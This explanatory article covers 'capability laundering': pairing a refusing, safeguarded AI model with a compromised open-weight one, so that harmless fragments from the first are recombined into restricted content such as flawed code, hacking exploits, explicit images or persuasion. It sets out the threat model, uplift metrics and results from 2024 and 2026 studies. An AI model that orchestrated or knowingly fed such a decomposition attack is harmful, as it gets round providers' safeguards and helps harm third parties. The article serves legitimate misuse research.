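# Combining a compromised AI model with a safeguarded one to produce restricted content

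## What it means to combine a safeguarded model with a compromised one

Providers, the companies that run AI models as a service, train their most capable language models to refuse harmful requests. They also safeguard the models by screening inputs and outputs with classifiers and by monitoring accounts. Many other models refuse little or nothing. Combining a safeguarded model with a compromised one means using both on a harmful task that neither would complete alone. The safeguarded model answers questions that are harmless in themselves, and the compromised model uses the answers to produce the content that the safeguarded model refuses to write.

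The safeguarded model, called the *target model*, is capable and refuses the harmful task, but it answers harmless questions relevant to that task. The *compromised model* does not refuse, and it is usually the less capable of the two. It may be a model for which someone has found a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent), an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) from which someone has removed the refusals, or a model released without refusals. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models with their refusals removed on the sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026.

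Researchers use several names for these roles. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) call them the "frontier" and "weak" models. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) call the target model the "consultant" and the compromised model the "orchestrator", and they call the whole pattern "capability laundering".

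Pairing the models is useful to an attacker because many harmful tasks, as Jones and colleagues observe, have a part that is hard but harmless and a part that is harmful but easy. A capable model can do the hard part even if it has safeguards, and a weaker model that does not refuse can do the harmful part. Developers release models on the assumption that a single model would have to do both. On that assumption, every released model should be safe, because the most capable models refuse harmful requests and the models that do not refuse are too weak for complex harm. Pairing gains an attacker little when the harmful part is itself the hard part, because the capable model refuses to do it.

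### The essay example and the flow of information

As a harmless example, suppose a school gives its students an AI tutor that will explain any poem, its vocabulary and its period, but has a rule against writing essays that students hand in for a mark. One student also has a weaker model on a laptop, without that rule. It writes fluent essays, but they usually fail because it misreads the poem and gets the history wrong. Understanding the poem is the hard part of the assignment, and the tutor is allowed to help with that. Once the weaker model has the tutor's explanations, it can easily write the essay that the tutor is forbidden to write.

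The student gives the assignment to the weaker model, which identifies the information it lacks and produces questions for the tutor, such as when the poet wrote the poem, what a certain word meant at the time, and why the tone changes in the last stanza. Splitting a task into parts that each look harmless is called *decomposition*, and the tutor's answer to each question is a *fragment*. The weaker model, on the student's laptop, then works the fragments into an essay, a step called *recombination*. The school receives the finished essay, but the tutor's provider sees only questions about a poem, which a student planning to write the essay unaided would also ask.

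Either a person or the compromised model can split the task, and Jones and colleagues studied both arrangements. Russinovich and colleagues argue that splitting by hand becomes impractical when there are many interdependent fragments, so they have the compromised model find the gaps, check the answers and decide what is still missing. In both arrangements, the compromised model has the full task and the target model gets a question that leaves out its purpose.

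This does not require breaching the target model's defences. Russinovich and colleagues describe an adversary who has an ordinary account, cannot change the target model or its safeguards, and does not interfere with the traffic. The target model can still refuse, and may well do so if a question reveals its purpose. But it can only base a refusal on what is in the request, and a question about a stanza does not show who will use the answer or for what.

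In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had made this point about misuse in general. One of their examples is that a model cannot know whether a task is part of somebody's homework. A tutor that had to be certain of never contributing to a ghostwritten essay would have to stop explaining poems, which would hurt every student who asks honestly. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual abuse material involving children, which it makes sense for a model to refuse without knowing the context. They also think that a provider can judge an account's history far more easily than a model can judge a single query, which is the idea behind monitors that read several requests together.

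### The formal threat model

Jones and colleagues define the pattern formally. An adversary has access to a set of models M. Each model m in M takes a prompt x and returns an output o = m(x). A test r identifies the output the adversary wants: r(o) = 1 if o is the restricted content, and r(o) = 0 otherwise.

The adversary works in turns. Before turn n there is a transcript of everything so far, that is, of which model received which prompt and what it returned:

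τ = {(m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)}

The adversary uses the set of models, the transcript and the test to choose the next prompt and the model that will receive it. We can therefore write the adversary as a function, a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ). The chosen model returns oₙ = mₙ(xₙ), and the adversary wins if r(oₙ) = 1. Otherwise another turn follows, and the adversary fails after N turns without success.

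For the essay, M contains the tutor and the weaker model, and r(o) = 1 when o is an essay on the set poem that would earn a pass. Suppose N is 10. On turn 1, the weaker model lists what it would need to know. On turns 2, 3 and 4, the tutor answers three questions. These four outputs score 0 because none of them is an essay. On turn 5, the weaker model receives the assignment again, this time with the tutor's three answers copied into the prompt. If the resulting essay would earn a pass, r(o₅) = 1. The two models have no direct connection, so the tutor's answers reach the weaker model only because they are copied from the transcript into its prompt.

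The tutor's provider can see only the entries of τ in which mᵢ is the tutor. In the example, these are turns 2 to 4, and each scores 0. Even if the provider ran a perfect copy of the test r on every output of the tutor, it would find nothing, because the entry that scores 1 comes from a model on somebody's laptop.

If M holds a single model, or several copies of one model, the adversary can vary only the prompts, and can succeed only if some sequence of at most N prompts gets that model to return an output with r(o) = 1. This is ordinary single-model misuse, which developers look for when they test a model before release. A second copy of the tutor would refuse the same essay, and a second copy of the weaker model would misread the same poem. The adversary gains only when the models in M have different strengths that complement each other. Adding a model to M never hurts an adversary who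 chooses well, because the adversary doesn't have to use it. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep reassessing a model for as long as it is in service, because each new release by anyone adds another model it could be combined with.

The threat model must also limit what the adversary can do alone. Otherwise, an adversary who could write the restricted output unaided could paste it into any model, ask for a copy, and meet the definition of success. Jones and colleagues describe two situations where such a limit is natural. In the first, someone wants to automate the misuse and has to fix a strategy in advance. In the second, models have become better at the task than any human. Their experiments mostly concern automation, and they found that pairs of models succeeded far more often than either model alone.

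The version that Jones and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 adds a definition of safety, based on how developers test models, under which a model is safe with respect to a harmful task if it fails to accomplish that task on its own. By this standard the tutor is safe because it refuses, and the weaker model is nearly safe because its essays are bad, but the pair is unsafe. Jones and colleagues reject the alternative of calling a model safe when it always refuses to produce harmful output, because they consider it both too strict and too lax. A spell-checker would count as unsafe, since it will correct a harmful text, while a new and very capable model would count as safe even if it made today's open-weight models dangerous. They prefer to treat safety as a property of all the available models together. This fits their evidence better than either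 single-model definition, though it makes a developer partly responsible for models that other people release.

### Uplift

How much does the target model contribute? *Uplift* is the success rate (or the score) with the target model's help minus that of the compromised model alone. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, write it as a formula for a set of tasks T, given here with a capital R for the rates because r already stands for the test:

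Δ(T) = R_attack(T) − R_weak(T)

R_attack is the share of tasks the adversary completes with the target model's help, and R_weak is the share the compromised model completes when asked directly.

Some invented figures for the essay example:

| Who writes the essay | Passing essays (invented) |
|---|---|
| Tutor, asked directly | 0% |
| Weaker model alone | 5% |
| The two together | 40% |

The uplift is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points. The calculation does not use the tutor's 0%, which shows that the rule holds when a student asks for an essay outright. Someone who tested only the tutor would see that 0% and report no problem.

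Subtracting the weaker model's own rate matters because the student has that model anyway. If that model had passed 38% of the time by itself, the same 40% for the pair would mean an uplift of 2 points, and taking the tutor away would hardly change what the school receives. Uplift therefore measures the target model's contribution, not the total harm. It also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Brown and colleagues set three conditions for a task that can reveal uplift: the weak model fails at it, the safeguarded model refuses it, and a strong model without safeguards can do it. The last condition ensures that the task is feasible. If even a tutor free of the rule couldn't explain the poem, the pair's failure would not show whether the rule had any effect.

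Russinovich and colleagues use a stricter comparison, counting as uplift only what the compromised model achieves with the target model and cannot achieve with its supporting software alone. A compromised model usually runs inside software that keeps its notes, carries out its commands and helps it recover from errors, and this software can raise the success rate without the target model. If a note-taking program alone raised the weaker model's success rate from 5% to 15%, for example, the target model would account for 25 of the 35 points. Russinovich and colleagues also criticise an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues because the helping model may have been as capable as the target model, so nobody could tell which model's ability had produced the answers.

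### Jailbreaks, split conversations and collusion

To jailbreak the target model, here the tutor, the student finds an input that gets it to write the essay. A classifier may then catch the essay in the tutor's output, and the developer can train the tutor to resist that input. In the paired pattern, the tutor does not write the essay or break any rule, so the developer has no faulty answer to correct. Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk would persist even for a model that nobody could jailbreak. They concede that they did not try hard to jailbreak the models in their experiments and that a better jailbreak might have outperformed the pair on some tasks. Russinovich and colleagues expect improving safeguards to make direct jailbreaks less worthwhile for adversaries, and decomposition relatively more attractive, but they did not measure this. The paired pattern can still involve a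 jailbreak, since that is one way the *other* model may have been compromised.

A student could also put all the questions to the tutor in one conversation and finish by asking it to combine its answers. The provider could then see the whole sequence, including a final request that the rule clearly covers. Russinovich and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work by Li and colleagues, arguing that modern safeguards would probably react because the target model itself had to reassemble the pieces. Adding a compromised model also widens the range of possible tasks. Glukhov and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a single censored model can serve a harmful end if every part of the task is harmless. With a compromised model, some parts can be openly harmful, as long as they are easy enough for that model to handle. To separate the effect of splitting the task from the effect of adding a second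 model, Jones and colleagues included a baseline in which one model handles all the parts.

Collusion between AI agents is similar in that several systems together bring about what one alone would not. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey, defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that the word generally refers to secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense. Collusion can arise without anyone intending it. The survey cites price-setting algorithms at German petrol stations, whose adoption was associated with a 28% rise in margins in markets with two competitors, apparently because the algorithms had learned that high prices were profitable. The tutor has learned nothing similar. It only answers the weaker model's questions, and the plan comes from the student. The survey nonetheless lists the work of Jones and colleagues among its examples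 of collusion that gets around safeguards, which stretches the word considerably. The distinction matters to defenders because methods for detecting collusion look for hidden messages between agents or signs of a shared aim. An inspection of the tutor would find neither, only plain questions about a poem and correct answers to them.

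## The first controlled experiments, in 2024

Jones and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern. They queried the models in April and May 2024 and published the results that June. The main figures are the same in the 2025 conference version. Their target models were Anthropic's language models Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in ascending order of capability, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. They paired these with six weaker open-weight models: Meta's Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B and larger Mixtral 8x7B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. The number in a name such as Llama 2 70B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

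These models have long been superseded. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives retirement dates of 21 July 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, 5 January 2026 for Opus and 20 April 2026 for Haiku, and OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* gives a shutdown date of 12 May 2026 for DALL-E 3. Nobody can repeat the experiments exactly through the companies' own services, and the success rates apply only to the models of early 2024. Russinovich and colleagues built on the experiments' design in 2026, replacing its fixed split with one that adapts to each answer.

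### Two designs and two baselines

In one design, which Jones and colleagues call manual decomposition, a person chooses how to split the task between the models. In the essay example, the student would decide in advance that, for every poem, the tutor explains it and the weaker model writes the essay. The researchers used this design for explicit images and for code with a planted security flaw.

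For tasks with no obvious place to divide them, the researchers used automated decomposition. The weaker model reads the full task and writes three related tasks that are harmless in themselves. The target model solves all three, and the weaker model then attempts the original task using those solutions. The student's laptop model might propose three permitted exercises on similar poems, pass them to the tutor, and use the answers as worked examples. The solutions need not be parts of the final product, and the weaker model cannot ask a follow-up question if they turn out to be useless. The researchers used this design for hacking scripts and for simulated political persuasion.

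Splitting may help even without a second model, just as an essay may improve if its writer makes notes first, so Jones and colleagues ran two baselines. In the single-shot baseline, one model gets the whole task in one prompt. In the single-model decomposition baseline, one model does all the parts, with the same kind of split as the pair. The pair's advantage over a single prompt is then the sum of two differences:

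pair − asked once = (all parts − asked once) + (pair − all parts)

The first bracket is the effect of splitting, and the second is the effect of bringing in another model. Either can be negative.

### Code with a planted flaw

In this task the adversary wants a program that does a stated job but contains a specified security flaw, which someone could exploit after other people have adopted the program. The researchers had 100 programming questions with three possible flaws each, which makes 300 cases. An attempt succeeded if the program worked as delivered and contained the flaw. These are the success rates in per cent:

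| Weaker model | Asked once | All parts | With Haiku | With Sonnet | With Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

The three Claude models scored 0% when asked once. When each model did all the parts, Opus and Sonnet still scored 0% and Haiku scored 3.0%. In 94.7% to 100% of cases, they failed because they refused.

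The clearest result is for Llama 2 70B. It succeeded in 2.0% of cases when asked directly, in 3.3% when the task was split and it did all the parts, and in 42.7% when Opus did the harmless part. Splitting therefore accounts for 1.3 points of the gain and the second model for 39.4. Refusals explain very little of the gain, because Llama 2 70B refused nearly half of the direct requests but only 3.0% when it did all the parts, and it still almost always failed. It lacked the ability to do the task alone, and Opus's harmless answers supplied most of what was missing.

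The other models' gains were uneven. With Opus, Mistral 7B rose from 24.3% to 49.7%, but Mixtral rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. Splitting the task without a second model lowered Mistral's rate by 7.3 points and Mixtral's by 9.0, perhaps because every extra step is another chance to break the program. Adding Opus then raised Mistral's rate by 32.7 points and Mixtral's by 15.0. Mixtral's net gain of 6 points is about 1.6 standard deviations by the study's own error bars, so it could be chance, and with Haiku Mixtral did slightly worse than alone. In a summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues write that combinations outperform individual models "sometimes by a factor of ten". That is true of Llama 2 70B, but Mixtral's best combined rate was only about 1.2 times its rate alone.

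The error bars are probably a little too narrow. They match a calculation that treats the 300 cases as independent, but each programming question appears in three cases, and a question that is easy for a model in one case is likely to be easy in the other two. This matters for differences of a few points, like most of those between the three Claude models, but hardly matters for a rise from 3% to 43%.

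### Scripts, images and persuasion

For the other three tasks, the success rates in per cent were as follows:

| Task and pair | Weaker model, asked once | Weaker model, all parts | Target model, asked once | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious scripts: Mixtral and Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Explicit images, everyday activities: Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
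| Explicit images, unrealistic settings: same pair | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Explicit images, unusual poses: same pair | 0.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |
| Persuasion of one simulated user: Mistral 7B and Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Persuasion of two simulated users: same pair | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

The script task had 130 cases, so Mixtral's rise from 10.8% to 21.5% means 28 working scripts instead of 14. The pair still failed in almost four out of five cases. Mistral 7B, the only other weaker model in this experiment, went from 3 working scripts to at most 8. Llama 2 could not be used because the target models' solutions were too long to fit into its prompt.

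Haiku's results on the scripts show why the all-parts baseline was necessary. Haiku succeeded on 3.8% of them when asked once but on 10.8% when it did all the parts itself, and its refusal rate fell from 85.4% to 55.4%. Someone who compared the pair of models only with a single prompt would have credited that improvement to the second model. Haiku did better with Opus's solutions (13.1%) than with its own, which Jones and colleagues take as a sign that combining can help even a safeguarded model. But the difference is three scripts out of 130, too few to support that.

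The image experiment used three sets of 100 scenes. Splitting helped a little in two of them, and DALL-E 3 added a further 10 to 42 points. The researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing how each was made. This is the only experiment in which no language model judged the results.

The evidence that the target model contributed is weakest for persuasion. The adversary had to write three short posts that would make a particular social media user think worse of a politician. For one user, splitting the task raised Mistral's rate by 20.7 percentage points, and Opus added only 3.7, about one standard deviation. For two users at once, splitting added 7.6 points and Opus 8.4. Jones and colleagues report that the benefit of combining grew from 5% to 33%, and infer that combining matters more for harder tasks. Both percentages are relative to Mistral's rate with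 splitting alone (71.7 is about 5% more than 68.0), which makes the contrast look larger than it does in points. Two conditions with a single pair of models are also weak evidence for a general rule about difficulty. The researchers tested only one pair because the prompts often ran to tens of thousands of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and rate limits meant that testing even one target model took days.

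### Does misuse grow as the models improve?

Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises with the quality of both the target model and the weaker model, and they expect misuse of model combinations to get worse as models improve. The full results support the link to quality better for the weaker model than for the target model.

For code with planted flaws, Opus was the best partner for four of the five weaker models, as the researchers point out, but its advantage was small. Replacing Haiku with Opus changed the success rate by between −1.0 and +7.7 points, averaging about 4, and none of these changes reached two standard deviations. Success also did not rise steadily from Haiku to Opus, as Sonnet, the middle model, did worse than Haiku with three of the five partners. In the script task, Mixtral had 23 successes with Haiku, 21 with Sonnet and 28 with Opus, while Mistral did marginally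 better with Sonnet than with Opus.

One possible reason is that the harmless work was too easy to reveal differences between the Claude models. The programming questions were at the level of an advanced class, and if Haiku could already answer most of them, a better model had little to add. The study does not report how often each Claude model got the harmless part right, which would have shown whether this was the reason. Whatever the reason, Anthropic released all three models as one family, in versions dated 29 February and 7 March 2024, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about what a later generation of target models would contribute.

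The choice of weaker model made a much larger difference. With Opus as the partner, the rates ranged from 4.0% to 49.7%. The rates did not always rise with model size. Llama 2 13B did worse than Llama 2 7B, and Mistral 7B did better than the much larger Mixtral and Llama 2 70B.

Refusals account for the odd result among the Llama models. Jones and colleagues used the weaker models as their developers had released them, and the two smaller Llama models still had effective refusal training. With Opus's code in the prompt, Llama 2 13B refused in 83.7% of the cases, Llama 2 7B in 45.0% and Llama 2 70B in 1.7%. Leaving out the refusals gives a different order:

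| Weaker model, with Opus | Cases answered | Successes | Success rate when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 165 | 30 | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Llama 2 70B | 295 | 128 | 43% |

The rate now rises with size, as the scaling claim predicts. This calculation is approximate, because the researchers counted any output that did not begin like a program as a refusal, and the 49 cases that Llama 2 13B answered may have been easier than the rest. It still suggests that the smaller Llama models scored low partly because they refused, so their scores underestimate how they would perform if fully compromised.

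The results for Mistral 7B and Mixtral are harder to reconcile with the claim. Neither model refused when given Opus's code, yet Mixtral, the more capable of the two on the script task, gained far less on the planted flaws. Evidently, a more capable model is not always better at altering another model's work. The study therefore supports only a modest version of the scaling claim, that a weaker model needs a certain level of ability before it can use the target model's help. Llama 2 13B falls below that level and Llama 2 70B above it, even after allowing for refusals. The results do not support a forecast of how fast the risk grows. Jones and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound on what combinations could do, because an adversary could also let the weaker model question the target model repeatedly, or train it to exploit the target model.

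### Limits of the evidence

Language models produced most of the test material. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming questions, the flaws and the hacking tasks. Jones and colleagues chose it because its questions were much more challenging than those of other models. They admit that the questions vary slightly less than human-written ones would, but argue that there was enough variety because the models often scored well between 0% and 100%, whereas on uniform tasks they would have scored close to one or the other. These intermediate scores show that the cases differ in difficulty, but not that they resemble what a real attacker would attempt. Because Claude 3 Opus was also one of the target models, the set may also favour questions it can answer.

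GPT-4 judged the programs in both coding tasks by reading them. The planted-flaw task alone produced about 12,000 outputs, too many for experts to label at a reasonable cost, and some of the researchers struggled to assess the code without a model's help. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) later warned that a model which assesses code without running it may reject correct programs and accept faulty ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cites a finding that large proprietary models such as GPT-4-turbo, which is from the same family as this judge, are the most reliable, but adds that verdicts depend on the choice of model, task format and prompt wording.

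Jones and colleagues reply that errors would affect single models and pairs alike. If so, the errors would make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the judge wrongly passes a share f of the failures and wrongly fails a share g of the successes. A true success rate p then appears as

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − g)

and the gap between two rates shrinks by the factor 1 − f − g. With f = 10% and g = 20%, for example, a true gap of 50 points would appear as 35. The individual rates would be unreliable, but the pair would still come out ahead.

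The reply fails if the judge's errors depend on who wrote the code, which can happen. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that every judge it tested underrated the correctness of human-written code. In the planted-flaw experiment, the pair's programs derive from Claude's code, and the judge may have been more lenient with code that looks professional. But leniency could explain Llama 2 70B's result only if GPT-4 wrongly passed about 40% of the pair's programs while passing almost none of Llama's own. This is hard to believe, and the image experiment, which used human labels, supports the same conclusion. Slight leniency could, however, have produced Mixtral's 6 points on the planted flaws.

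GPT-4 simulated the audience in the persuasion experiment by reading a user's past posts and predicting how that user would react. The posts came from accounts run by a Russian disinformation operation. Jones and colleagues call the experiment "entirely synthetic". Its rates measure how often GPT-4 predicted that a fake user would react as intended to another model's output, so they are not evidence about whether that output would change real people's minds.

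The researchers did not test a strong model without safeguards, so their figures do not show how much of the target model's ability the pairs recovered. They also did not test the weaker model with harmless help from another source, such as a textbook or existing public code. With Opus's help, Llama 2 70B gained 39.4 points over working alone, but an attacker who can find working programs elsewhere might need Opus less.

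Finally, because Jones and colleagues made only weak attempts to jailbreak the target models, the 0% for Opus on the planted flaws shows only that it refused under light pressure. The researchers reply that their experiments hold the adversary's strength fixed, and that an adversary of the same strength achieves more with two models than with one. Human attackers also have limited strength, they argue, so combining models would remain useful to them if jailbreaks became very difficult or impossible. This argument is sound, but neither it nor the experiments show how many attackers would combine models while jailbreaks still work.

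## Controlled experiments with the models of 2026

The experiments of 2024 fixed the division of work between the models in advance and used language models to judge most of the results. In a study that Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft published in September 2026, the compromised model can ask the target model a new question whenever it gets stuck, and in the hacking tasks an ordinary program checks whether the result works.

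The term *capability laundering* describes a pattern in which the user draws on the target model's ability through answers it is allowed to give, although the model withholds that ability when asked for the whole task. The similar term "intent laundering", from *Intent Laundering* (2026), refers to the wording of test prompts, not the use of a second model.

The target models for the hacking tasks were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. For the biology tasks, xAI's Grok-4.3 replaced Opus. These models were far more capable than the target models of 2024, but they were not the strongest in existence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 rates it as substantially less capable at hacking than the company's own Mythos Preview. The compromised models were versions of four open-weight models that no longer refuse requests: Google's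 Gemma-4-31B and Gemma-4-12B, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers ran all four locally, which was possible because the models are small.

### Four conditions and a rule for counting tasks

In each round of an assisted attempt, the compromised model reads the current state of the task and may ask the target model a question. It then takes a step of its own or submits an answer. The target model sees each question on its own, without the full task or its earlier answers, and can refuse to respond.

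Even when an assisted attempt succeeds, the compromised model might have managed with its software alone, or the target model might have been willing to do the whole task for anyone who asked. To rule out both, the researchers compared four conditions:

| Condition | Who attempts the task | Limits on the target model | Result needed for the task to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Target model | Its provider's safeguards | It solves the task |
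| Added policy | Target model | Its provider's safeguards and the study's policy | It refuses |
| Software only | Compromised model | (takes no part) | It fails |
| Assisted | Compromised model, with the target model's answers | Its provider's safeguards and the study's policy | (this is what the study measures) |

The added policy is text that instructs the target model to help with ordinary programming and defensive security but refuse to help with attacks. The compromised model has the same supporting software in the last two conditions, so only its access to the target model changes.

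A task counts if the target model can solve it but refuses it under the added policy, and the compromised model fails it with the software alone. In every condition, a model gets up to three attempts, and one success is enough. The researchers read the transcripts to confirm that the target model had explicitly refused rather than tried and failed. They fixed the list of tasks before letting the compromised model ask anything.

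Let C be the set of tasks that pass these tests for one compromised model, one target model and one benchmark. For each task t in C, let S(t) = 1 if the assisted compromised model solves it within three attempts, and S(t) = 0 otherwise. The uplift is then

U = (sum of S(t) over all t in C) / (number of tasks in C)

On the CyBench benchmark, 14 tasks passed the tests for Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.5. Gemma-4-31B solved eight of them with GPT-5.5's answers, so U = 8/14, or 57%.

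This agrees with the definition of uplift as a difference between two success rates. The compromised model's own rate on C is zero by construction, so the uplift is 57% − 0% = 57 points. But the 57% is only the share of tasks in C that the model solved with help. The researchers ran 43 CyBench tasks in total, and over all of them the same eight successes would add 8/43, or about 19 points.

### Results on the hacking tasks

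In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) at Stanford University assembled tasks from professional-level hacking competitions in which contestants must find a secret string, the "flag". An answer must match the flag exactly. *Cybench* also splits each task into intermediate steps, because many of the tasks were beyond the models of 2024. BountyBench, a benchmark by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), uses real software in which people have found security flaws. The model must produce a working attack, which the grading program accepts only if it succeeds on the flawed version and fails once the flaw is repaired. The researchers could score 43 of these cases.

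Each cell shows how many of the tasks in C the compromised model solved with help:

| Compromised model | CyBench, with GPT-5.5 | CyBench, with Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8/14 | 7/9 | 3/9 | 2/3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6/21 | 6/15 | 0/22 | 0/13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6/16 | 4/11 | 0/9 | 1/4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2/21 | 4/15 | 2/15 | 1/8 |

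Gemma-4-31B gained the most. GPT-5.5 had solved 32 of the CyBench tasks in the raw condition, and 14 of those are in C. Going by the study's description, the other 18 were left out because Gemma-4-31B had already solved them with its software alone. GPT-5.5's help raised its total from 18 to 26 of the 32.

The percentages come from small samples. A 95% confidence interval for 8/14 (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 33% to 79%, and for 2/3 from 21% to 94%. Russinovich and colleagues write that Gemma-4-31B recovers 33–67% of the gap on BountyBench, but this range is based on three different tasks, two of which it solved with either target model. On CyBench, its successes cover ten different tasks.

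Comparing Gemma-4-31B's 57% with GPT-5.5 to its 78% with Opus is also misleading, as the researchers point out, because the two sets of tasks differ. Eight CyBench tasks are in both sets, and Gemma-4-31B solved five of them with GPT-5.5 and seven with Opus.

The help did little for the hardest problems. Gemma-4-31B solved none of the tasks labeled hard in the benchmark, and across all the models only one hard task went from unsolved to solved (Muse-Glimmer-30B solved it with either target model). This is only a rough indication, because 19 of the 43 tasks have no difficulty label.

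Some of the measured uplift could also be luck, because of how the tasks were chosen. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task at each attempt will fail three times in a row with probability 0.9³ = 73%, and the task then counts as one that it cannot do. In three further attempts without any help, it would solve the task with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27%, and the study would record this as uplift. Rerunning the software-only condition on the chosen tasks would have shown how often this happens, but the protocol does not include a rerun. The researchers do call the results on these tasks "primarily descriptive" because of how they selected them. Luck could explain one or two of the eight successes on the 14 tasks, but it cannot plausibly explain all eight, because Gemma-4-31B would need a success rate of about 25% per attempt on tasks that it had just failed three times.

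The comparison lacks a control that the 2024 study had. Asking a question gives the compromised model access to a stronger model's knowledge, but also to a second model that works on one small problem apart from the rest of the task and can spend up to ten minutes testing its answer. None of the four conditions lets the compromised model question a copy of itself, which would provide the fresh context and extra time without the extra ability. In the 2024 study, Claude 3 Haiku almost tripled its success rate on malicious scripts by doing all the parts of a split task itself. It is unclear how much of Gemma-4-31B's gain also comes from splitting up the work, though Haiku's baseline was a single prompt, while Gemma's already included software that lets it work step by step.

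### Why the compromised model's skill sets the ceiling

The target model answers only the questions it is given, so the compromised model has to identify what information it lacks, ask for it in a self-contained question, check the answer, and fit it into work that may already involve many steps. If it fails at any of these, even a perfect answer won't help.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can limit the result. Suppose a task needs five fragments, the target model answers every question correctly, and the compromised model uses each answer properly with probability q. If the five uses are independent, the chance of finishing the task is q⁵, which is 59% for q = 0.9 and 8% for q = 0.6. A better target model cannot raise either figure, because all the answers are already correct.

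The results for the two Gemma models fit this pattern well. They can be compared fairly on the 14 CyBench tasks that GPT-5.5 could do but neither Gemma model could do alone. With GPT-5.5's help, Gemma-4-31B solved eight of these tasks and Gemma-4-12B solved none. If the two models were equally good at using help, the chance that the larger one would solve all eight of the tasks that only one of them solved would be 1 in 256. On the nine corresponding tasks for Opus, the larger model solved seven with Opus's help and the smaller model solved none.

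Gemma-4-12B did make gains on four other CyBench tasks and three BountyBench tasks, but Gemma-4-31B had solved all seven with its software alone. Even with the target models' help, the smaller model did not catch up with what the larger one had done without it. A better open-weight model can therefore replace some of the help an attacker would otherwise need from a safeguarded one.

Model size only partly explains the results. Muse-Glimmer-30B is about as large as Gemma-4-31B, yet it succeeded on none of its 35 chances on BountyBench (22 with GPT-5.5 and 13 with Opus), while the much smaller Gemma-4-12B succeeded on three of 23. A model's score without help also does not predict how well it does with help. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench cases with the software alone, but GPT-5.5's answers helped Gemma-4-31B solve three more and Qwen3.6-27B none.

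Russinovich and colleagues compared the records of Gemma-4-31B and Muse-Glimmer-30B on one BountyBench case. Gemma asked each target model three questions. It first examined the material itself, then asked about the problem holding it up, tested the answer, and went on to the next problem. Muse asked 18, 21 and 27 questions in its three attempts with Opus, and Opus explicitly refused 19 of these 66. A bigger problem than the refusals was that Muse kept asking Opus to look at files only Muse could open and asking about facts it had already received. All six of Muse's attempts failed, three with each target model. The researchers note that Gemma and Muse differ in training and in other respects, so a single case cannot show which difference mattered.

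The choice of target model made less difference. Muse solved the same six CyBench tasks with GPT-5.5 as with Opus. Of the tasks in both of Qwen's sets, it solved four with either model and a fifth only with GPT-5.5. In 2024, Jones and colleagues similarly found that replacing the weakest Claude model with the strongest changed the results by a few points, while replacing the weaker partner changed them by tens of points. However, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 are both very capable, and the study did not include a mediocre target model, so it does not show how capable the target model has to be.

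Research unrelated to misuse offers some support. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measures how much accuracy language models lose on harmless mathematics problems when they pass the work from stage to stage instead of solving each problem whole. Gemma-4-12B, the weakest of the four models on CyBench, lost 37 percentage points on one standard set of problems. Most of this model's traceable loss came from the stage that receives the work, not from the handover itself. A compromised model that has to build on another model's answers is in a similar position, although the Microsoft tasks are longer than the mathematics problems.

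The researchers expect larger open-weight models to plan better and make better use of the target model's answers, but they did not test any. A stronger compromised model also solves more tasks alone, which leaves fewer where the target model can help. Its total success can therefore rise even as the measured uplift falls.

### A gap that the study itself created

In this study, the "raw" target model is the model as its provider serves it, with all the provider's safeguards running. Served this way, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 25. On BountyBench, GPT-5.5 solved 23 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 14. The results above include only tasks that the raw models solved.

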